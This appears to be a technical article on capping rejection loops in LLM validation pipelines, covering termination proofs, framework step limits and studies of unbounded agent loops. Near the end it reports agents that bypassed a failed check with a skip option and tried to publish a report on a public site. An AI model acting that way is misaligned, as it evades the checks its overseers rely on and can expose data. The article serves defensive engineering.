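The release rule stays the same because each type of output has its own list of required annotations. The summary's list doesn't require a personal-data annotation, so the summary can go out without one. The other three types still need a pass before any text from the model goes out. Anyone who reviews the list can also see the exception.

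Fixed code has to decide which row applies, using facts such as the recipient and the number of addresses, because a model that could label its own reply "internal summary" could avoid the check. *AuthGuard-R* applies the same principle to approvals. Low-risk actions need one approver, medium-risk actions need two, and high-risk actions need a larger number set in advance. The model can't lower the risk level by describing the action differently.

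Staff will occasionally need to release something that the policy would hold. If they have no approved way to do that, they may switch off the check for everyone. A safer override would cover one email, record who approved it and expire within minutes. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security quoted Nicole Scott of Replica Cyber, who advised organisations to ask who had approved their emergency changes and whether they had a plan to reverse them. An override that expires by itself doesn't need a separate plan to reverse it.

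## Why must a rejection loop have a limit that the model cannot change?

Without such a limit, a rejection loop ends only when the model writes a draft that the gate accepts, which may never happen. Unlimited retrying is the simplest rule and usually works, so a developer may not notice the problem until a request arrives that can't succeed.

### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose the gate in the customer-reply example accepts each draft with probability *p*, independently of the drafts before it. The chance that it rejects all of the first *K* drafts is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The mean number of drafts, *E*, follows from a short argument. The pipeline always writes one draft, and with probability 1 − *p* it is then back where it started, so

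```
E = 1 + (1 − p)E,   which gives   E = 1/p
```

| Chance that a draft passes | No acceptance after 3 drafts | After 10 | After 100 | Mean number of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 72.9% | 34.9% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 97.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 100 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | never ends |

If *p* is above zero, the chance that all *K* drafts are rejected shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. The loop then ends *with probability one*, which is weaker than ending on every run, because no number of drafts is certain to be enough. If *p* is 0.5 and the company sends 20,000 emails a month, about one email a month will need more than 14 drafts. Each extra draft is also another chance for a validator to accept a faulty one.

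If *p* is zero, the loop never ends. A broken validator makes *p* zero, as described earlier, and so do contradictory checks. For example, if the company adds a validator that rejects any reply without an order number, but the personal-data validator treats order numbers as personal data, no draft can satisfy both.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a real loop that used up all its attempts on every run because the agent process kept returning empty output. No log entry recorded the cause, and only the cap stopped the loop.

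*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives another example. One model answered questions and another criticised the answers, for at most six rounds. When only the critic's approval could stop the loop early, all 80 questions ran to the sixth round. Both roles used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a better critic might have approved sooner. But a developer relying on that approval to end the loop could not have known when it would come.

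More often, *p* is probably zero for only a few requests, which makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose half of drafts pass for 99% of requests, and none pass for the other 1%. The overall pass rate for first drafts is then 49.5%, almost the same as 50%, but 200 of the month's 20,000 emails would loop forever.

Real drafts aren't independent either. A model that learns why the gate rejected its draft may do better next time, or it may repeat the mistake. Shrivastava measured how much the meaning changed from one draft to the next, on a scale from 0 to 2. The median change was 0.022, and the answers after six rounds scored no better than the first drafts. A nearly identical draft will usually get the same verdict, so the table may overstate how much retries help. But the critic in that experiment gave general feedback, and a specific reason such as "remove the phone number" may help more.

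### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, tried to prove that a loop of this kind ends without a cap. Their LLM-Verifier Convergence Theorem concerns systems in which a language model writes software and a *formal verifier* tries to prove mathematically that the software meets its specification. The work passes through four stages:

1. The model writes the code.
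2. The code compiles.
3. The system finds *loop invariants*, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop in the code.
4. A solver completes the proof.

The process repeats the retry model above for four stages. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the system tries the same stage again. If δ is above zero, the process finishes with probability one and takes 4/δ attempts on average, or 1/δ per stage.

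With δ = 0.1, the mean is 40 attempts. Dantas and colleagues call 4/δ a worst-case ceiling, but it is an average, and in their own model 42% of runs take longer than 40 attempts. A developer choosing a cap needs the chance that a run is still unfinished after *K* attempts, which is the chance that fewer than four of them succeeded:

```
P(unfinished after K) = Σ (j = 0 to 3)  C(K, j) × δ^j × (1 − δ)^(K − j)
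```

Here C(*K*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* attempts out of *K*. For δ = 0.1 the formula gives 42% at 40 attempts and 1% at 97, which matches the 99th percentile of 97 in the paper's simulations. The paper's formula for long runs gives at most about 0.15% at 97 attempts, so a timeout based on it would be too short. The paper also gives the mean number of attempts as 4/δ − 3, which can't be right, because with δ = 1 the system would pass four stages in a single attempt.

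The theorem's main weakness is the assumption that δ is above zero. If a specification contradicts itself, no program can meet it, and the last stage never succeeds.

Dantas and colleagues tested the theorem with 90,000 simulated runs, 10,000 for each value of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. All of them finished, and the averages closely matched 4/δ. But the simulation didn't use a language model or verifier. For each run, the program added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes. The match confirms the arithmetic but can't show that δ is above zero in a real system, because the simulation used only values above zero. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

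They do list success rates from other studies, ranging from 0.36 to 0.88, as typical values of δ, but these are averages over many problems. For example, GPT-4 repaired 54.3% of a set of security flaws at the first attempt. It may have a 54.3% chance of repairing each flaw, or it may always repair 54.3% of them and never repair the others. Both would give the same average, but in the second case nearly half the loops would never end.

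The theorem also assumes that δ stays constant. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get worse as its context fills up with earlier attempts, and they suggest clearing the context when the success rate drops. If the chance of success keeps falling, a loop may never end, even if that chance never reaches zero. For example, if the first draft has a 50% chance of passing and that chance halves with every attempt, 29% of loops never end.

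In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava similarly claimed that each round of criticism must bring successive drafts closer together until they settled on one text. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that language models behave this way, and replaced it with a proof that the loop stops at its cap for any sequence of drafts, including an adversary's.

### Why a capped loop always ends

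For the customer emails, the loop looks like this:

```
function handle(request):
    remaining = 3
    feedback = none
    while remaining > 0:
        remaining = remaining - 1
        try:
            email = write_draft(request, feedback)
            annotations = validate(email)
        catch error:
            continue
        if release(email, annotations) == RELEASED:
            return RELEASED
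        feedback = reasons(annotations)
    transfer_to_person(request)
    return TRANSFERRED
```

The number of attempts left, `remaining`, starts at three. Every pass lowers it by one, and the loop ends when it reaches zero, so there can be at most three passes. This proof makes no assumption about what the model writes, so it holds even if the model is confused or hostile.

This applies a method that Floyd (1967) set out for programs in general in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* and credited to ideas of Perlis and Gorn. The method proves that a program ends by finding a quantity, now called a *ranking function*, that every step decreases and that can't decrease forever. Both conditions are necessary. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses a language model to suggest ranking functions and a separate tool to check them. It gives an example of a plausible suggestion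 that fails because its values can drop below zero.

The attempt counter works as a ranking function because the program controls it. The number of faults in a draft would not work, because a model that removes a phone number may add an address, leaving the count unchanged.

In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) used Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to prove the same result for agent loops. An agent with a limit of *n* steps stops within *n* steps, even if it never decides that it has finished. However, the proof depends on conditions that an ordinary program can easily break.

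Every path through the loop must lower the counter. In the code above, the subtraction comes first. If it came last, a validator timeout would raise an exception, `continue` would skip the subtraction, and the loop would run for as long as the outage lasted. Any smaller loop that reruns a validator on the same draft after a missing annotation must also lower a counter on every path, either its own or this one.

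The model must not be able to write to the counter, so the counter belongs in ordinary code. An agent that keeps count in its own notes, or reports the attempt number in its reply, can get the number wrong by accident, for example when a long conversation is summarised. No optional setting should be able to disable the cap either. In Shrivastava's program, the cap is the only stopping rule that can't be turned off.

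The counter also has to survive a restart. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software reads from a log on disk how many times it has restarted earlier work. When they removed this safeguard in a test, the run never ended, because each crash reset the count in memory. The program should record each attempt before starting it. Otherwise, an attempt that crashes the program halfway through a draft would not be counted, and the pipeline could crash and restart on the same request indefinitely. The program should keep one count for each customer request, since a counter attached to a draft or a session would return to zero with each new one.

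Finally, each call must end, as Liu and Bhardwaj et al. both assume in their proofs. If a validator hangs on the first draft, the counter stays at two and the customer waits forever. The calling program must therefore enforce a time limit on each call to a model or validator. Limiting the length of the output also helps control the cost. With 60 seconds for a draft and 10 seconds for each of two validators, one pass takes at most 80 seconds and three passes take at most four minutes, plus a moment for the gate.

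Bhardwaj and colleagues never cut a check short, because an interrupted check yields no verdict, so their guarantee depends on every check finishing on its own. A pipeline that fails closed can safely interrupt a validator, because the annotation is then missing and the gate rejects the draft.

With these conditions in place, a company can calculate the maximum cost before running anything. Liu gives the example of an agent limited to 20 steps at $0.01 per model call, which can cost at most $0.20. This assumes one model call per step. If both validators in the customer-reply pipeline are language models, each pass takes three calls, so three drafts can take nine.

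### Retries inside retries

The cap of three drafts limits only the outermost loop. Other parts of the program may retry as well:

- The client library sends each request to the model service up to three times if the service fails to respond. AWS documents this number as the default for one of its libraries.
- The drafting function calls the library up to three times if the reply is empty or cut short.
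- The rejection loop asks the drafting function for up to three drafts.

Together they allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 model calls for one email, although no developer wrote a number larger than three.

The program still ends, but a single counter no longer proves it, because the inner counters refill. Floyd's method covers this case with lists of numbers. Write down the retries left at each layer, starting with the outermost:

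```
(2,2,2) → (2,2,1) → (2,2,0) → (2,1,2) → … → (0,0,0)
```

Floyd ranked such lists by the first number in which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. So (2,1,2) ranks below (2,2,0), even though its last number is larger. Every call therefore moves down the ranking, and there are only 27 possible lists.

If the model service is failing because it is overloaded, these extra calls make the overload worse. Nextpoint, summarising the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, gives the example of five layers that multiply the load on the lowest one by 3^5, or 243. It advises retrying at only one layer. Developers also need to agree on whether a limit includes the original request. The AWS limit of three attempts does, but "three retries" can mean four attempts, and three layers of four attempts allow 64 calls.

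Unlike nested loops, steps that can restart each other may never end. Suppose one step looks up the customer's order and another writes the reply. If the reply keeps failing, the writing step requests a new lookup and resets the lookup's retry count. If the lookup can do the same to the writing step, each count resets before it reaches its limit, and the two steps can continue forever.

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with one limit, *R*, on the number of restarts in the whole run, which nothing refills. The total is then

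```
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the attempts allowed at each step)
```

With two steps of three attempts each and at most two restarts, the maximum is 3 × 6 = 18 attempts. Their software will not run a workflow that allows restarts but lacks this overall limit. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which describes a way for language models to analyse programs, also calls for a global limit when the analysis can start over.

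Agents that delegate work also need to share one limit. Liu's proof assumes that each pass starts at most one further pass. If an agent instead divides its task between two subagents and gives each a copy of the remaining allowance, the number of passes can double at every level. A limit of 20 would then permit more than a million passes, while a single counter shared by all the agents would cap the total at 20.

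For the customer emails, the simplest approach is probably to set one limit on model calls per request and count every layer's calls against it. Popular agent toolkits already offer various limits, but according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent programs, the important question is whether a limit covers the path that repeats.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a general way to describe the difference between "eventually finish" and "finish within three attempts". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped just repeats its last state. A *property* is a set of such runs. They define two kinds:

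- A property is a *safety property* if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right.
- A property is a *liveness property* if every unfinished run can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

| Rule for the pipeline | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never send an email without its annotations | Safety | Sending the email breaks the rule, and nobody can take it back |
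| Eventually finish | Liveness | Even after 1,000 rejections, the next draft might pass |
| Never start a fourth draft | Safety | Starting the fourth draft breaks the rule |

In the technical sense used here, a rule against starting a fourth draft is a safety property even if the draft would be harmless.

This distinction determines what a running program can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far, and Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce "eventually finish", because a program that is still running might yet finish. Similarly, Schneider notes that the rule that nobody waits forever for a shared resource becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum wait. An attempt cap changes a rejection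 loop's rule in the same way, from "eventually finish" to "finish within a fixed number of attempts", which is a safety property.

The cap alone doesn't guarantee that a pipeline will finish within three attempts. If the third draft hangs, the pipeline never starts a fourth, so it satisfies the last rule in the table without ever finishing. This is another reason to put a time limit on each call.

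Schneider also notes that monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, they can't enforce "Send the customer a correct reply within three drafts", because no monitor can make the model write a correct reply. The pipeline can guarantee that it will finish only because refusal and transfer to a person also count as finishing.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The two kinds are usually proved differently. A developer proves the release rule by showing that no path through the code reaches `send` unless every required annotation is a pass, and proves that the loop ends by showing that the counter always falls. A reviewer can check the two proofs separately, and neither depends on how good the model is.

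But a pipeline with a cap of zero would satisfy both rules and still be useless, because it would transfer every request to a colleague without writing a draft.

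## How often do real agent programs lack a working limit?

Nobody knows the true rate. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Xinyi Hou and colleagues, July 2026), the largest search so far, found loops without a working limit in 47 of 6,549 open-source agent projects, or 0.7%. Its method misses some loops, so the true rate is probably higher.

### How IAL-Scan works

Hou and colleagues were looking for *infinite agentic loops*. These are paths through a program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective bound. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's source code without running it. On the customer-reply pipeline, it would work roughly like this:

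1. It extracts the parts that matter: the model call that writes a draft, the calls to the validators, the feedback added to the next request, and the counter of remaining attempts.
2. It connects them in a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can lead to another. Some arrows come from the framework. In LangGraph, a toolkit that represents an agent as a graph of steps, one line of setup can send rejected drafts back to the writing step, so the code contains no visible loop.
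3. It searches the graph for cycles. It keeps those that an agent can actually reach and that repeat something costly or make the stored conversation grow, and drops harmless ones such as reading search results page by page.
4. For each remaining cycle, it works out what decides whether the cycle continues, and whether a limit covers the whole of it.

The counter in the customer-reply pipeline covers the cycle from draft to gate and back, so IAL-Scan would report nothing. When no limit covers a cycle, IAL-Scan raises an alert. GPT-5.5 then reads the relevant code and can discard the alert, but it can't add new ones. People review the remaining alerts.

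### Why an exit is not a bound

Nearly every loop has an exit condition. In bisheng, one of the projects in the study, the code for one family of models repeats until the model returns a reply without a tool call, which it normally does. Each web search adds two messages to the conversation, and the code sends the longer conversation back to the model.

IAL-Scan records this exit but doesn't count it as a bound, because the model's output controls it. The termination proof for capped loops needs a number that the program itself lowers on every pass, and bisheng's loop has none. Someone who can influence what the agent reads might be able to keep it searching.

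The `break` statement in the same code exits only the inner loop over the tool calls in one reply, and the outer loop continues. A hurried reviewer could mistake the `break` for a second exit from the outer loop.

By this strict standard, a confirmed failure is a loop that nothing in the code would stop if the model kept giving the wrong kind of output. Hou and colleagues confirmed each failure by reading the code, so they don't know how often any of these loops runs endlessly in practice. They do cite user reports of endless loops in two popular frameworks. In one framework, an agent kept going until it hit the framework's limit.

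### What the search found

The projects were Python applications on GitHub with at least one star, containing 33 million lines of code in total. Hou and colleagues left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed the alerts independently and confirmed 68 failures. They agreed on 94.6% of the alerts and settled the rest by discussion.

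| Kind of loop without a working limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The largest group concerns validation pipelines most directly, since a rejection loop is a kind of retry. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up the bill for model calls and 19 could fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

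### Why 0.7% is a floor

Hou and colleagues looked for missed failures only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not in the other 6,285. They ran two other methods on the 264 projects, a coding agent and a model that read files one by one, and checked 239 places that only these methods had flagged. Seven were real failures.

GPT-5.5's filtering also discards real failures. Three runs produced the same 340 candidates, but the alerts left after filtering included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The headline result comes from the first run, and the manual review covered that run's 74 alerts. Some of the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded in that run may therefore be real failures.

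IAL-Scan also handles only Python programs built with eight frameworks, and it can miss loops that depend on a project's own scheduling code.

The figure isn't a failure rate for loops either, because the study doesn't report how many of the 6,549 projects contain a loop that needs a limit. A project without such a loop can't fail in this way. Companies' private software may lack limits more or less often than public projects on GitHub.

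### Two loops from the study

LiteRAG is an open-source project with a planner that requests a plan from a model. In outline, the code does this:

```
success = false
while not success:
    while not success:
        try:
            plan = parse(model(request))
            success = true
        catch parsing error:
            continue
    if plan is rejected:
        success = false
```

If the reply doesn't parse, the inner loop discards the error and calls the model again. If the plan parses but LiteRAG rejects it, `success` goes back to false and the outer loop starts over. No retry cap, time limit or spending limit covers either path.

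LiteRAG fails closed because it blocks any plan it can't read, but this also means it can run forever. Capping only the inner loop wouldn't prevent this, because each rejected plan would reset the count.

The second case comes from NVIDIA, which publishes a *blueprint*, or ready-made starting point, for a customer-service assistant. One part of it deals with empty replies:

```
while true:
    result = model(messages)
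    if result has no tool calls and no text:
        messages = messages + "Respond with a real output."
    else:
        return result
```

This is a sensible response to one empty reply, but if the model keeps returning nothing, the assistant keeps adding the same sentence and resending the whole conversation.

The context window would eventually stop this loop, but far too late. Models process text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word. Suppose the conversation starts at 4,000 tokens, each retry adds 10, and the window holds 200,000. The conversation would outgrow the window after about 19,600 retries, and by then the model would have read about two billion tokens. After 100 retries the total would be about 450,000, nearly 90% of it from resending the original conversation, so limiting the length of the history would save little here. Replacing `while true` with a loop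 of three attempts would solve the problem, as long as the program also has something to do when the third attempt fails.

### The limits that frameworks provide

Developers rarely have to build a limit from nothing, because the popular frameworks include one.

| Framework | Setting | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | 25 steps | Raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | 10 turns | Raises an error, or returns an output that the developer prepared |
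| CrewAI | `max_iter` | 20 iterations | The agent must give its best answer |

The LangGraph default comes from *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a reference page by LangChain, the company behind the framework. OpenAI's *Runner* shows that the company's toolkit has a default, and a copy of the interface that Tessl published gives its value as 10. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, the prepared output at that limit is a message asking the user to narrow the request.

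CrewAI's *Agents* lists the third default. A release gate still has to check the "best answer" from an agent that has run out of iterations, just like any other candidate. CrewAI also has a setting much closer to an attempt cap. According to codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, `guardrail_max_retries` limits how often an agent retries after a validator rejects its output. The default is three retries, which probably means four drafts.

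LangChain warns that disabling `max_iterations`, a setting in its older agent runner, may cause an infinite loop. AutoGen lets developers limit the number of turns in a conversation or end it when a message matches a particular text. The second option depends on an agent writing that text, so it isn't a bound by Hou and colleagues' standard. Of the 68 failures Hou and colleagues reported, 22 were in AutoGen projects, second only to LangGraph with 23.

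### How a limit can miss the loop

All 68 failures were in programs built with frameworks that offer limits. Sometimes the developer hadn't set one, but a program can also have a limit that doesn't cover the loop.

A limit may count the wrong thing. LangGraph's limit counts *super-steps*, which are rounds of the graph's scheduler. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi, a user of the JavaScript version, was puzzled that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls stayed under a limit of 50. Another user explained from the source code that tool calls made at the same time count as one step, so the run had used only about 35 steps.

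By the formula in that reply, each model call and the round of tools after it take two steps, so a limit of 25 allows 12 model calls. If a developer adds a hook that runs before every model call, such as an input check, each pass takes three steps and the limit allows eight model calls. A company that relied on this limit to cap its drafts would lower the cap whenever it added such a check.

More seriously, LangGraph doesn't count the repeats of a loop inside a single step. NVIDIA's loop over empty replies sits inside one function, which has the form of a LangGraph step. If LangGraph runs that function as a step, a thousand retries count as one super-step, so they never trigger the limit of 25.

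Unlike a loop inside one step, a cycle between separate steps has every pass counted by LangGraph. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives two steps that point at each other as the typical cause of the error. LangGraph would therefore stop any of the 23 LangGraph failures that are cycles between steps running under the default limit. IAL-Scan is meant to accept a framework's default limit as a bound, but the published results don't separate loops inside one step from cycles between steps, so it's unclear whether the 23 include any such cycles.

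A limit can also cover too little of the program. For example, a program may limit an agent's turns but restart the agent with a full allowance when an evaluator rejects its work.

CrewAI has a gap of this kind in its optional planning stage. When planning is on, the agent reflects before it starts the task, and the setting `max_reasoning_attempts` limits how many times. The setting has no default value, and without one the agent tries "until ready". The limit of 20 iterations may not apply to planning, since planning comes before the task. Planning is off by default, so the gap affects only developers who turn it on without setting `max_reasoning_attempts`.

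Sometimes the program doesn't use the limit that the developer chose. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set LangGraph's limit to 100. This worked on a local computer, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. That mistake only ended some runs early. If a developer had lowered the limit to 10, runs might have continued past it without the developer noticing, because nothing would have failed. At least one LangChain component ignores any limit below 25 and uses another setting or the default, so a developer who entered 3 to allow three drafts would get a much higher limit.

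Developers also raise limits to make errors go away. LangChain advises checking for an unintended cycle first, but for large graphs it suggests raising the limit, for example to 1,000. If an endless loop caused the error, the program will then run 40 times as many steps before stopping.

The six false alarms in the IAL-Scan study involved working limits that were hard to see. One program kept its counter outside the loop, another relied on a default of three iterations, and a third combined a retry budget with time limits. A colleague who edits the code later may also miss a limit that a specialised tool failed to detect, and could remove it by accident.

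Even a limit that covers the whole loop doesn't cap the cost of each step, because the amount of text per step can vary widely. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured agents that used over 60,000 tokens on a query, at up to 658 times the usual cost. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured up to ten times the usual amount of reasoning. In both cases, the agents still mostly completed their tasks. A pipeline therefore also needs a token or spending limit for each request.

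### Missing limits in configuration files

Many agents have a configuration file that specifies the model, instructions, tools and sometimes a step limit. Liu, who proved that step-limited agents terminate, also built a *lint tool*, which scans these files for known kinds of mistakes. Several of its 26 rules concern stopping. One flags a step limit of zero, which makes the agent return its input unchanged. Another flags a group of agents with no limit on turns or rounds and no message that ends the conversation.

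The most important of these rules checks for a `terminate` tool, which an agent can call when it has finished. Liu ran the rules on 835 configurations from GitHub, and 483 had no such tool.

| Configuration without a `terminate` tool | Severity | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No other way to stop either | Error | 88 |
| Has a step limit, so the agent can be cut off | Warning | 95 |
| The framework normally ends the run | Information | 300 |

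Liu regards a `terminate` tool as the proper ending and a step limit as a forced cut-off. In the IAL-Scan study, Hou and colleagues have almost the opposite priorities. They put the step limit first because the model decides whether to call `terminate`. Both approaches make sense for their purposes, since an agent that always reaches its limit is badly designed even though it stops. For a validation pipeline, though, the 95 configurations with only a step limit are safer than any with only a `terminate` tool. Liu's tool has a separate rule that warns about a missing step limit.

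The 88 errors make up 10.5% of the configurations, about 15 times the share of projects in the IAL-Scan study. Most of the gap is probably due to the two tools analyzing different files. Liu's first analysis covered only the configuration files, and a program's Python code can supply whatever its configuration leaves out. The paper's headline figure, that 94.1% of configurations are "structurally incomplete", has the same weakness, and it also counts files with no instructions or no model, so it doesn't measure endless loops.

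Liu inspected the projects behind 50 of the reported errors to find out how often the code supplied the missing limit. Only 27 of the errors (54%) were real. When the tool also analysed the Python code, it identified 22 of the 23 false alarms, so 96% of the remaining reports were real errors.

Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false alarms, but that check didn't test this. The 50 errors it covered concerned missing instructions, models and step limits, not the `terminate` tool. The counts of step-limit errors are inconsistent. The survey lists one such error among all 835 configurations, but the sample of 50 contains 14.

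The finding about Python code is more certain, and it matters to anyone who reviews an agent. A program may set a limit in its code even if its configuration file has none. If the file does set a limit, such as 20 steps, the program may still restart the agent every time a validator rejects its work, and a reviewer could find that only by reading the code.

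## How many rejections should be allowed, and what should happen at the limit?

About three drafts is a reasonable limit for the customer-reply example. Most ordinary requests succeed by then, and each further attempt mainly gives a faulty draft another chance to get past the validators. At the limit, the pipeline should refuse the request or hand it to a person. It should never send a draft that the validators have rejected.

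### What the cap changes

Call a draft good if the validators ought to pass it and bad if they ought to reject it. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt produces a good draft that passes, *b* the chance that it produces a bad draft that passes, and *s* = *a* + *b* the chance that anything passes. If attempts are independent, the pipeline reaches attempt *j* with probability (1 − *s*)^(*j* − 1), and sends a bad draft there with probability *b*. Adding these up over a cap of *K* attempts gives

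```
bad email sent   =  b + (1 − s)b + … + (1 − s)^(K−1) b  =  (b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K)
good email sent  =  (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K)
nothing sent     =  (1 − s)^K
```

Suppose 80% of drafts for an ordinary request are good, and the validators pass 95% of good drafts and 2% of bad ones. Then *a* = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and *b* = 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. If a request is hostile and the model never writes a good draft for it, then *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.02.

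| Attempt cap | Ordinary request: bad email sent | Ordinary request: nothing sent | Hostile request: bad email sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 23.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.52% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.07% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.52% | under 0.001% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.52% | under 0.001% | 87% |
| None | 0.52% | 0% | 100% |

For ordinary requests, the cap hardly affects safety. The chance of a bad email levels off at *b*/*s*, and retries greatly reduce the number of customers who get no reply. For hostile requests, almost every extra attempt adds risk. Without a cap, the loop can end only when a validator makes a mistake, so it always sends a bad email eventually. The same happens when an innocent request has contradictory requirements.

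A developer who looked only at ordinary traffic would see refusals fall while the error rate stayed flat, and might reasonably conclude that allowing 20 attempts is as safe as allowing three.

Under the same assumptions, the chance of sending a bad email is at most *K* times the validators' false-acceptance rate, which gives a quick rule for setting the cap. If the company allows three drafts and wants that chance below 1% even for hostile requests, the validators can pass at most about one bad draft in 300. The *PolicyGuard* validator described earlier passed 3.5% of the prompts it should have rejected. At that rate, at least one of three independent bad attempts would pass about 10% of the time.

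*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for good answers in a slightly different setting. A system generates a fixed number of candidates and submits a random one from those the validator accepted, or nothing if the validator accepted none. The chance of success cannot exceed *a*/*s*, however many candidates the system generates.

### Which attempt is one too many

A company doesn't know in advance which requests are hostile. Suppose 1% of the month's 20,000 requests are, and the rest are ordinary.

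| Attempt cap | Bad emails sent | Requests left for staff | Bad share of drafts accepted at the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 4,869 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 106 | 1,295 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 114 | 448 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 119 | 246 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 123 | 195 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 126 | 181 | 25% |

The last column gets worse, although the validators haven't changed, because ordinary requests mostly succeed early. The hostile share of the remaining requests rises from 1% at the start to 42% after three rejections and 93% after five. A pass on the sixth draft is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, even though the two annotations look identical.

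Raising the cap from three to four sends about 198 more good emails and five more bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad email costs less than 41 times what a good one saves. That limit falls to 12 times for the fifth attempt and three times for the sixth. If a bad email costs 50 times what a good one saves, the cap should be three. If it costs 200 times what a good one saves, even the first attempt isn't worth making, and staff should write the replies until the validators improve. Including the price of the model calls would lower the cap a little further.

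Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern with real models. They generated 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and used its own rather thin tests as the validator. A correct solution earned one point, a faulty one that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and returning no solution scored zero. When faulty solutions carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, in some cases five or fewer, and zero for some weak models, even with computing treated as free. Those models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that the best number of attempts was finite.

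In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in quality directly. They sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted a solution. Human experts then examined a random sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong when acceptance took two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight.

These rates are far higher than those in the email example, largely because a solution could pass the check by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, which Rao and colleagues call a lucky guess. The exact rates won't carry over to other validators, but the upward trend probably will, because it occurs when the harder problems are left until last.

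Rao and colleagues also had two language models judge the accepted solutions. Both found the same rise, but they reported error rates of 24% and 13% in the group where the experts found 49%. A company that uses another model to audit its late acceptances may therefore greatly underestimate their error rate.

### When attempts are not independent

An average success rate can hide requests that never succeed. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Based on the measured success rate for each problem, the expected figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

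Newer models have the same difficulty. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic and found that its error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single average did not describe the results. The estimate that 1.3% of ordinary requests fail three times is therefore probably too low. A company can get a better figure by counting how many of its own requests remain unresolved after each attempt.

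Switching to a different model after a rejection may help less than expected. The per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly did poorly on the same problems.

Dependence between attempts can also reduce the risk from hostile requests. If the model keeps writing nearly the same bad draft and the validator keeps giving the same verdict, a hundred attempts are no more dangerous than one. But a company shouldn't count on this, because an attacker can reword the request. It is safer to estimate the benefit of retries from measured data and the danger from the formula for independent attempts.

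Even that formula can give too low a figure if each rejection pushes the model towards something worse. In one case from Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's classifier blocked that attempt.

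Suppose a hostile request has a 2% chance of getting a bad draft accepted on the first attempt. If that chance stayed the same, at least one of three attempts would succeed 5.9% of the time. If it doubled with each attempt, to 4% and then 8%, that figure would rise to 13%.

### Whether feedback helps

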